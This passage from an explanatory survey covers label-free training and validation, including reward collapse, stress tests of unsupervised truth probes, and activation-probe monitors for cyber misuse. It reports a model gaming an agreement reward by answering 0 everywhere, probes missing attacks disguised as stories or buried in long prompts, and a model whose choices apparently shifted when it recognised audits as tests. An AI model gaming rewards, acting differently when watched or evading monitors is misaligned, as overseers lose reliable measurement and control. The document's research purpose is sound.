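| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
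| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA, where one model got slightly worse. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, so they had not simply memorised answers to the training questions.

Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical ability. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only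 from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### Collapse

The gains can disappear with longer training on more questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on three other benchmarks roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell steeply as the reward jumped. The collapsed model responded to every question with near-random text followed by almost the same final answer.

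A model rewarded for agreement among its own solutions can get the best possible score by giving every input the same answer, as with entropy minimisation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 training steps on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel. All its solutions agreed, so it received full reward.

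Other label-free rewards fail in different ways. In experiments by He and colleagues with five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy rose and then fell under nearly all settings. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made the solutions too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy per token produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

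Training remained stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This helps explain why test-time reinforcement learning did so well on AIME and AMC, which have only a few dozen problems each.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model of N questions, each with two possible answers. Let z_i be the log-odds that the language model answers "yes" to question i, and write

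z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only that question, v is a general tendency to answer "yes", and λ is the strength of that tendency's effect. On average, training changes z_i at the rate

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions).

With three samples per question, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of "yes". For each question, F pushes the model towards its current majority answer.

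As N grows, each question gets a smaller share of the training, so the first term shrinks. The second does not, because every question contributes to the shared tendency. If half the questions lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. But a small chance imbalance grows as long as most questions are undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. More questions take longer to settle, which gives the imbalance more time to take over. Collapse begins at roughly

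N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λ² ln[F*/F(a)] )

questions, where δ is the initial imbalance, a is the initial confidence in log-odds, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. By this formula, raising the initial confidence from 60% to 70% makes the critical number about five times larger.

In Ding's experiments with a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory's predictions, calculated from the untrained network, underestimated how often collapse would occur. Most of the collapses reported in this literature occurred in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models that start out more confident may be more stable.

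A bonus for varied answers across a batch, similar to the variety term in SHOT, does not solve the problem. In the transformer, it stopped the model from favouring one answer overall, but the instability moved to another pattern shared between questions, and accuracy still suffered. Using such a bonus also means choosing its strength. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mostly settled on the same letter for 64 multiple-choice questions. With a bonus for exploring other answers, every run collapsed at 0.8 times the strength the theory required, and none did at about 1.2 times.

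### Remedies that need no labels

Shafayat and colleagues took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept them fixed, so the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the pseudo-labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing votes. Over three passes through the data, keeping only the one-third of the problems with the clearest majorities also delayed collapse.

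However, fixed votes keep the original model's errors, and clear majorities can be wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with external tools before the vote, so a common wrong answer can lose the vote. This works where a program can check the reasoning, as in much of mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to the original question with answers to a rephrased version. One variant was stable on one set of mathematics problems but collapsed on another.

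### How researchers chose when to stop

Stopping training at peak performance is an obvious precaution, but finding the peak usually requires labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with correct answers. The checkpoint that did best on this sample was also close to the best on the other benchmarks. This safeguard is effective and needs few labels, but the full procedure then depends on some labelled data.

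Zuo and colleagues set the length of training in advance according to the size of the dataset, with 80 passes for AIME, 30 for AMC and 10 for MATH-500. A developer could copy these numbers without labels. Their choice of other settings is harder to copy, because they identified bad batch sizes and temperatures (which control how varied the sampled solutions are) from failed runs on AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks on which they report results. Entropy stayed high throughout those runs, which a developer could have noticed without labels.

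He and colleagues propose the "Model Collapse Step", the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, as a quick way to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. They define reward accuracy as the share of majority rewards that match the rewards correct answers would give, so the measure requires correct answers, although they describe it as needing none.

The reward alone is a poor guide to accuracy. With 32 training problems, it rose to nearly 1 while accuracy remained high, but with large sets it also rose while accuracy collapsed. The distance between the trained and original models' predictions is more informative. Shafayat's team saw it jump just as accuracy began to fall. In He's experiments, however, it was only about twice as large with 512 problems, where training collapsed, as with 32, where it did not. A developer without labelled results from earlier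 runs would therefore struggle to choose a threshold for detecting collapse.

In 2021, Ethan Perez and colleagues pointed out that studies of language models learning from a handful of labelled examples had often used much larger labelled sets to choose the wording of the prompt. When they chose prompts using only the handful, those prompts performed barely better than randomly chosen ones and far worse than prompts chosen with a proper validation set.

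### Training for work that people cannot label reliably

In the mathematics experiments, the researchers withhold known correct answers. For some future tasks, people may be unable to tell which answers are correct, for instance because the work is beyond their expertise. Three approaches are meant to prepare for such tasks.

Easy-to-hard training uses labels only on tasks that people can check, so the easy tasks are the source domain and the hard ones are the target. In 2024, for example, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions to problems from the three easier levels of a mathematics dataset, then used its grades to train models on the two harder levels. The method assumes that the model learns a general notion of correctness from the easy tasks rather than a shortcut that works only on those tasks.

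Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, uses labels on the target tasks themselves, but lets a weaker model write them. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor who makes mistakes. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

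If a weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, then training on the weak labels has recovered 60% of the gap. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance when an extra loss term favoured its own confident predictions. Such a term helps when the strong model is right to disagree with the weak labels, but does harm when it is confidently wrong. Calculating the share recovered requires correct labels, which are unavailable in real use.

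Internal coherence maximisation, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses no outside labels. It starts with rough true-or-false labels for a set of statements and changes them step by step to increase

α Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled statements) − (number of logical contradictions),

where p is the model's own probability and α is a weight. Good labels are therefore ones that the model could guess from the rest. Fine-tuning on them matched fine-tuning on correct labels for small training sets. But labels that record whether each statement sounds left-wing could also be easy to guess from one another, and the score would reward those as well.

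### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unsupervised elicitation methods find the truth or merely something prominent in the data. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods prompt the model and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". Bootstrapped prompting, which is related to coherence maximisation but takes less compute, repeatedly puts the model's own earlier labels into the prompt as examples.

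Other methods train a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal values. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, does so without labels. For each claim, it takes one version ending in "True" and another ending in "False", and minimises

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term asks for opposite answers and the second for confident ones. A probe that outputs 0.95 for whichever version is correct and 0.05 for the other has a loss of 0.0025. So does a probe that outputs 0.95 for whichever version agrees with a professor mentioned in the prompt.

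The first stress test added such distractions. The models had to choose the correct solution from two for each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, with a line in the prompt stating that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. Unusual punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the models.

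The researchers also used political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt was about correctness, all methods except ensembles of one type of probe gave answers that matched the political-leaning labels better than the correctness labels. On online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual content, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual content.

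The second test changed the proportion of correct claims in the unlabelled training data. Many probe methods subtract the average internal values of the "True" and "False" versions separately, to remove the effect of the final word. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "True" versions are right and all the "False" versions are wrong, so the subtraction may remove the truth signal too. Probes got significantly worse when all the GSM8K solutions were correct but, unexpectedly, not when all were incorrect.

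The consequences were more serious for computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, either harmless or part of an attack that downloads and runs malware. Canavan and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as one might expect in practice, only an easy-to-hard probe trained solely on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The real task may be harder than the test, because 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones contained a command from a weaker model, which may have given the methods an irrelevant clue.

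The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. The researchers measured this by

½ Var(G) / [ ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)² ],

where G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics and μ is their average. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 80% if they have the same average but the political scores vary half as widely. Every method without labels on the target scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A user could not have told from the scores which questions had answers.

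Canavan and colleagues tested combinations, which they had hoped would do better. They trained probes on a mixture of easy labels and the unsupervised loss, and combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or its accuracy on the easy task. Some combinations were less affected by some distractions, but none was reliable across the tests. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which might do better.

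### Where labels entered the stress tests

Even in these tests, the unsupervised methods had some help from labels. A probe reads the values at one layer of the network, and Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on unmodified GSM8K. For political statements or computer commands, this means using a setting chosen on another labelled dataset, which a developer could do in practice, but for the modified GSM8K problems it is close to tuning on labelled target data.

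Training a probe without labels also doesn't establish which end of its scale means "true". The researchers chose the direction with the higher AUROC, so a probe that scored 0.2 counted as 0.8, and none could score below 0.5. A developer who guessed the direction wrongly would get 0.2 from the same probe and trust the statements that are more likely to be false. The methods were unreliable even with this help, so the negative result is stronger than the scores alone suggest. The help also makes the positive scores higher than a developer with no labels should expect. A few labelled examples would usually be enough to determine the direction of a good probe, but only if they come from the task itself, because a distraction can point one way on easy examples and the other way on hard ones.

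## Safety monitors with no labelled deployment data

Most of the probes in those stress tests were trained without labels from the task itself. Developers who want to monitor a deployed language model generally instead train a probe on labelled conversations written by another language model (the source domain), then run it on unlabelled real conversations (the target domain).

An activation probe classifies text from its activations, the list of values x_j that a middle layer of the language model produces for each token j. The simplest probe multiplies them by learned weights w, averages over the n tokens and adds a constant:

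s = b + (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j.

If s exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and the developer can block the reply or send the conversation for a check that uses more compute. The probe needs almost no extra compute, because the language model computes the activations anyway. Having a second model of similar ability read every conversation could double the compute required.

Labelled real examples are scarce for the things developers most want to catch. If one conversation in 10,000 asks for help with an attack, someone would have to read about three million random conversations to find 300 such requests, whereas a language model can write 300 in minutes.

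### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested this approach on three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training samples. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these samples and tested them on 14 other collections of conversations, four to six per concept.

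The study measures performance by AUROC, where random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a monitor gives three harmful replies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful reply scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The general prompt gave the writing models only a definition of the concept and an example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test collections. The table shows the average AUROC with 590 samples, calculated from Checkervarty's results.

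| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The probes in the last column were trained on labelled conversations from the test distribution. Their scores show that the activations contain the necessary information, so the shortfall in the other columns comes from the synthetic data. More data of the same kind did not always help. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the instruction data from the general prompt, AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 samples to 0.71 with 590.

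Failures of instruction following are harder to detect than high-stakes situations because a reply can fail in many unrelated ways. It might refuse a harmless question, contradict a document the user supplied, or answer the previous question again. A probe trained on one of these failures learns little about the others, whereas a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation, such as medical notes, also learns to detect other kinds.

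### A transfer test that needs no deployment data

A developer can check in advance how well one kind of example covers the rest:

1. List the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers.
2. Have a language model write labelled examples of each kind.
3. Train a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the others.
4. Repeat this for every kind and take the median, T.

This reverses leave-one-domain-out validation, since the probe trains on one domain and is tested on all the rest. T was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. Checkervarty uses it to estimate how many times more samples a mixed training set needs than a set containing only the kind being tested:

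R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

If every kind covers the others perfectly, T and R are both 1. If no kind helps with any other, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction following, with six kinds, the formula gives 3, but the measured value was about 6. On real conversations T was only 0.59, so probes transferred more easily between the generated kinds than between the real ones. The test ranked the three concepts correctly, but it cannot detect a kind of conversation that the developer forgot to list.

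Checkervarty also used labelled real conversations for early stopping. Each probe trained for up to 200 passes through its data, and a labelled development set determined when to stop. The development conversations came from the same sources as the test collections, though none appeared in both. Target-like labels therefore helped even the probes trained with the general prompt, as well as those in the transfer test on generated data. A developer without such labels might do worse than 0.71, though the study does not measure by how much. The development set for instruction following had 404 conversations, and probes trained directly on 80 of them reached 0.79.

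### When synthetic tests favour the wrong probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect people using a language model called Beam for cyberattacks. The synthetic data came from an automated campaign in which one model tried to get harmful help from another. The researchers also had real deployment conversations and data from two vendors.

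They report partial AUROC, which measures performance only at false-alarm rates up to 10%, because a monitor that interrupts more harmless work than that would be little use. They rescale it so that guessing still gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The two training sets in the table were about the same size, at 325,469 and 316,228 labelled passages.

| Training data | Tested on the synthetic campaign | Tested on deployment and vendor data |
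|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Campaign, deployment and vendor data | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Adding deployment and vendor data raised the score on that traffic by 0.138. A developer who validated only on synthetic conversations would have kept the first probe, because it scored slightly higher on them.

Testing on variations within the campaign did not reveal the problem. Training on simulated tools and testing on tools that actually ran lowered the score by only 0.012, and changing which model generated the conversations lowered it by at most 0.029. A probe can therefore perform well on every variation its developer thought to generate and still perform badly on real traffic.

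Alfano and colleagues used a language model, rather than people, to label the deployment conversations. The model divided each conversation into passages and answered a long series of policy questions about each passage. Other developers could do the same with their own traffic, if they are allowed to read it. But the same procedure produced the test labels, so the scores partly measure how well the probe imitates the labelling model. When the team examined passages in harmful conversations that the probe had flagged and the labelling model had called harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

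### Variety in the training data

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that directly asking GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages produced examples that relied too much on particular words. So they had it first invent a wide range of situations, then write messages about each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

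Probes trained on this data had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, most of them written by people. The probes still relied on some shortcuts. For example, one flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The test may also have been easier than real use, because the researchers left out ambiguous conversations.

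Prompts also vary in length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without long prompts and chose every threshold on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short, harmless but flagged | Short attacks missed | Long, harmless but flagged | Long attacks missed |
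|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.1 | 9.5 | 82.1 | 0.0 |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

On short prompts, the five probes look similar. On long ones, the first two miss nearly every attack, because a request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of the average. The third flags most harmless prompts, because a longer text has more chances of a high score somewhere. If each stretch of 1,000 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing at least one.

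Taking the highest average over a short window mostly solves this without long training examples. Training on long prompts also works, but it required 22 times the resources. The window method did not help with every kind of shift. The same probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, a form absent from the probe's training data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

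They also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This helped only a little. The version they kept often did much worse on the test data than the best of the 100, which is another case of underspecification.

### A threshold that gives a different rate in use

A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a developer needs. The probe by McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even that detection rate depends on a threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms on the test data, whereas a developer usually has to set the threshold on validation data.

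Suppose the scores of harmless validation conversations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful ones follow a bell curve with mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and detects 75% of harmful conversations. In deployment, all the scores may move up or down together, for instance because real conversations are longer. The table shows how such shifts affect the results for 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones.

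| Change in all scores | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful conversations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Up by 0.5 | 0.98 | 3,400 | 88 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.98 | 240 | 57 |

AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the conversations by score has not changed. If the scores fall, the developer sees fewer alarms and might think the monitor is working better, although it now misses 43 harmful conversations instead of 25.

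Alfano and colleagues measured this effect in real data. They set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless validation conversations and applied it unchanged to each source.

| Source | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 0.21% | 92.1% |
| Deployment data | 1.32% | 72.7% |
| Gray Swan (vendor, conversations with agents) | 1.75% | 77.0% |
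| Handshake (vendor, single questions about cybersecurity) | 3.61% | 93.2% |
| SWE-chat (ordinary coding sessions) | 0.09% | not tested |

The false-alarm rate over the whole test set, which excludes SWE-chat, was 0.98%, almost exactly as intended, because the test and validation sets contained nearly the same mixture of sources. A customer whose traffic resembled the Handshake questions would get about 17 times as many false alarms as one whose traffic resembled the synthetic campaign, although the vendor figures come from only a few hundred conversations each. The probe had more false alarms and detected less on deployment data than on synthetic data, so moving the threshold could not fix both.

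Calibrating on synthetic conversations alone would have raised the false-alarm rate. A looser threshold, set for a 5% false-alarm rate on the validation data, flagged 2.48% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.93% of harmless deployment conversations. A threshold that flags 1% of the harmless synthetic conversations lies between the stricter and looser thresholds, so it would flag between 1.32% and 6.93% of harmless deployment conversations.

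When harmful conversations are rare, a developer can correct the false-alarm rate without labels by adjusting the threshold. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has a false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 1.0%, however good the probe is. The detection rate remains unknown, because measuring it requires harmful conversations from the same traffic.

### Safety tests as validation data

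A safety test of the language model itself is also a validation set, because developers use the model's behaviour on test inputs to infer how it will behave with users. If the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, the results misrepresent its behaviour in deployment, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. The AI company Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026. According to its safety report, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the model's transcripts from automated behaviour audits showed internal signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These figures are estimates, because a judge model assigned the scores from readings of the model's internal activity.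 According to cheema, the report gives little indication of how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is in use, or by how much.

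## What a few target labels add, and how to limit harm without them

A hospital that cannot label its whole archive may still be able to pay a radiologist to read 100 randomly chosen images. If a model is right on about 60% of them, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points,

so the true accuracy is probably between 50% and 70%. As in the adaptation experiments, such a sample can catch a collapsed model but cannot separate two good ones.

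Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because images on which they agree add nothing to the difference in accuracy. Suppose two pneumonia classifiers disagree on 10% of images. The difference between their scores is 0 on an image where they agree and +1 or −1 where they disagree. Over 100 random images, the average difference has a standard error of about √(0.10/100), or 3.2 percentage points.

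The hospital needs no labels to find the cases where the two models disagree. If it labels 100 of these cases and the first model is right on a share p, that model's overall lead in accuracy is 0.10 × (2p − 1), with a standard error of about 0.10 × 2 × √(0.25/100), or 1 percentage point. The hospital would need to label 1,000 randomly chosen cases for the same precision. If one model is truly two percentage points better, the hospital would pick the worse one about 27% of the time using 100 random labels, but about 2% of the time using 100 labelled disagreements.

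Labelling only the images where two models disagree does not show how accurate either model is, since both may be wrong on the images where they agree. A hospital that requires 80% accuracy still needs to label a random sample of its images to check whether a model meets that requirement.

### Choosing what to label with many candidates

With dozens of candidate models, a program can choose which example to label next after each new label. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) start with every model equally likely to be the best. Each correct prediction multiplies a model's probability by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is a parameter, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. With ε = 0.4, a model with four more correct predictions than a rival becomes about five times as likely as that rival to be the best. Across 18 collections of models, the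 method found the best one with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* describes a later method, CODA, which also learns from the candidates' agreement:

1. Average the candidates' predictions for each input and use the top class as a provisional label.
2. Use these labels to make a first, uncertain estimate of how often each candidate confuses each pair of classes.
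3. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. Request the label that should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, then update the estimates.

CODA selected a model within one point of the best model's accuracy using fewer than 25 labels on over half of 26 tasks, and fewer than 100 on over 80%. The researchers could tell when the selected model was this close because they knew all the labels, but a user has only CODA's own probabilities, which start from a consensus among the candidate models that may be wrong.

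### Using labels to select or to train

A developer can also train on target labels, but a model's accuracy on its own training examples overstates its accuracy on new ones. Holding back half of 100 labels for testing, instead of testing on all of them, raises the standard error of the accuracy estimate from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Selecting a model takes less information than training one because it only has to distinguish a few candidates, but it cannot produce a model better than the best of them.

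Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation*, use the same labels for both. For each batch:

1. The current model makes its predictions.
2. A person labels about 3% of the images, which the program chooses to be uncertain and unlike one another.
3. The program adapts a copy of the model with each of seven settings, without using the labels.
4. It selects the copy with the best combination of low error on the labelled images and closeness to the unadapted model's predictions, smoothed over recent batches.
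5. It trains the selected copy on the labels.

The table shows error rates in per cent for Tent. ImageNet-D changes the style of the images.

| Procedure | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-D | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 82.0 | 59.0 | 43.5 |
| Tent, average over settings | 73.1 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Tent, best fixed setting | 63.0 | 52.9 | 18.1 |
| Selection by labels alone | 90.5 | 62.7 | 21.4 |
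| Selection with closeness and smoothing | 62.6 | 52.6 | 17.8 |
| The same, plus training on the labels | 58.4 | 48.7 | 15.9 |

Selection by labels alone did worse than no adaptation on two of the three datasets. Only two images in each batch of 64 ImageNet images are labelled, and a choice that works for those two can make the model worse on later batches. With the two safeguards, selection matched the best fixed setting, and training then reduced error by another two to four points.

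Selection was still necessary with training. When Li and colleagues kept the training step but chose settings by entropy, the error on ImageNet-C was 94.7%, almost the same as with the worst settings.

Labelling 3% of the CIFAR-10-C stream takes about 4,500 labels. Labelling only every tenth batch reduces this to about 450, and the error was still only 17.1%. However, the procedure needs each label before the next update, and in medicine a confirmed diagnosis may take weeks.

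In *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*, Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026) adapt cancer-detection models from colon tissue to breast-cancer metastases in lymph nodes. The source model assigns too many target images to one class, so their method lowers that class's probability on the most uncertain of these images and preserves the other predictions. The adaptation uses no target labels, but the researchers state that they chose settings and checkpoints on a separate labelled validation set.

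For one of their three base models, average accuracy over six targets rose from 49.3% to 67.1%, but accuracy at one medical centre fell from 58.7% to 41.3%. The validation set there had only 38 images, which gives a standard error of about eight points. The researchers list enough settings for hundreds of combinations, so the winning one may have scored best by chance. They cite another team that labelled 300 target images for validation, which would reduce the standard error to about three points.

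### How many labels a prediction set needs

A prediction set can list several labels. It contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold, and the score is often 1 minus the model's probability for that label. Suppose a model gives pneumonia 60%, heart failure 30% and healthy 10%. The scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.75 gives the set {pneumonia, heart failure}. To include the correct label 90% of the time, the developer sets the threshold near the 90th percentile of the correct labels' scores on labelled examples.

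Overall coverage, the share of prediction sets that include the right label, can be high even when the sets fail for an entire class. If 95% of patients are healthy, and the sets include the right label for 95% of healthy patients but for none of the sick ones, overall coverage is still about 90%. Han and colleagues therefore ask for 90% coverage in every class.

Their proof that no label-free rule can do this efficiently under unrestricted shift also shows how many wrong labels such a rule may have to include. Suppose 5% of target X-rays show ordinary pneumonia and another 20% look unusual. The unusual ones might all show pneumonia, or none might. A rule that must cover 90% of pneumonia cases either way has to list pneumonia for at least 87.5% of the unusual images, and all of those entries are wrong if none of the unusual images shows pneumonia.

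With labels from the target, the developer can set a threshold for each class. Even the highest of m labelled scores is too low a threshold if all m examples come from the easiest 90% of the class, which happens with probability 0.9^m. For K classes and a total failure probability of δ, Han and colleagues require

0.9^m ≤ δ/(2K).

With δ = 5%, this means 42 labels per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345. With fewer labels, the procedure puts the class in every set, which is safe but useless. Accurate thresholds need more labels per class, in proportion to (log K)/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the threshold, so halving the error takes four times as many. The paper proves that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

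Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed. If pneumonia appears in 1.2% of images, as in the NIH collection, finding 42 cases requires labelling about 3,500 randomly chosen images.

The experiments used source labels to set either one threshold for all classes or one per class. Each cell gives the single-threshold result, then the per-class result.

| Shift | Overall coverage (%) | Coverage of weakest class (%) | Average set size |
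|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1 → 88.1 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Photographs with added noise | 83.8 → 82.4 | 38.7 → 66.9 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1 → 97.4 | 19.2 → 86.4 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2 → 94.5 | 45.6 → 61.7 | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, new sensor | 50.1 → 49.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 0.8 |

Separate thresholds helped greatly on clip art but hardly at all with the new sensor, and the source data did not show in advance how much they would help.

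On the first task, with 60 actions, thresholds set from 19 target labels per class protected the weakest classes less well than source thresholds did. Target labels became more useful than source thresholds at about 42 per class, or 2,500 in total. With 79 labels per class, the version with a guarantee returned sets more than four times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds. A hundred labels in total therefore cannot guarantee reliability for every class when there are many classes.

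### Falling back on the unadapted model

Without labels, a developer can run the unadapted model alongside the adapted one and compare their predictions on each batch before releasing them. If the developer uses the unadapted predictions whenever the two models disagree on more than 5% of a batch, adaptation can lower accuracy on any batch by at most five percentage points. It can also raise accuracy by no more than five points, which would rule out most of the average gain of almost 16 points that Li and colleagues measured for Tent on CIFAR-10-C.

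Caps on the size of weight updates give no such guarantee, because a small change in the weights can alter many predictions. Resets limit how long damage lasts only if they are frequent enough. All these protections depend on the unadapted model being good enough to return to, and none of them detects when that model has failed too.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also pass some inputs to a person, for example when its confidence is low or the input's features are far from those of any source example. Suppose 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model is right on 50% of those and 90% of the rest. Passing the unfamiliar inputs to a person raises the model's accuracy on the inputs it still answers from 82% to 90%.

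Abstention assumes that errors are concentrated among the inputs that look unfamiliar. Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, so abstention may catch none of the resulting errors. It also misses errors caused by a familiar clue that has become misleading, such as colour in Colored MNIST. After a large shift, the model may abstain so often that it is of little use. The staff's answers provide new labels, but only for difficult cases, so they do not measure overall accuracy.

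### Monitors that raise an alarm

A statistical monitor watches the stream for evidence of change. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use imaginary bets. For each target input, they calculate u, the share of source inputs with lower prediction entropy. If the entropies have not changed, u averages 0.5. The monitor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it each time by

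1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where ε is a stake that it sets from earlier inputs. With a stake of 1 and u at 0.8, the money grows by 30% per input and passes 20 units after 12 inputs. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

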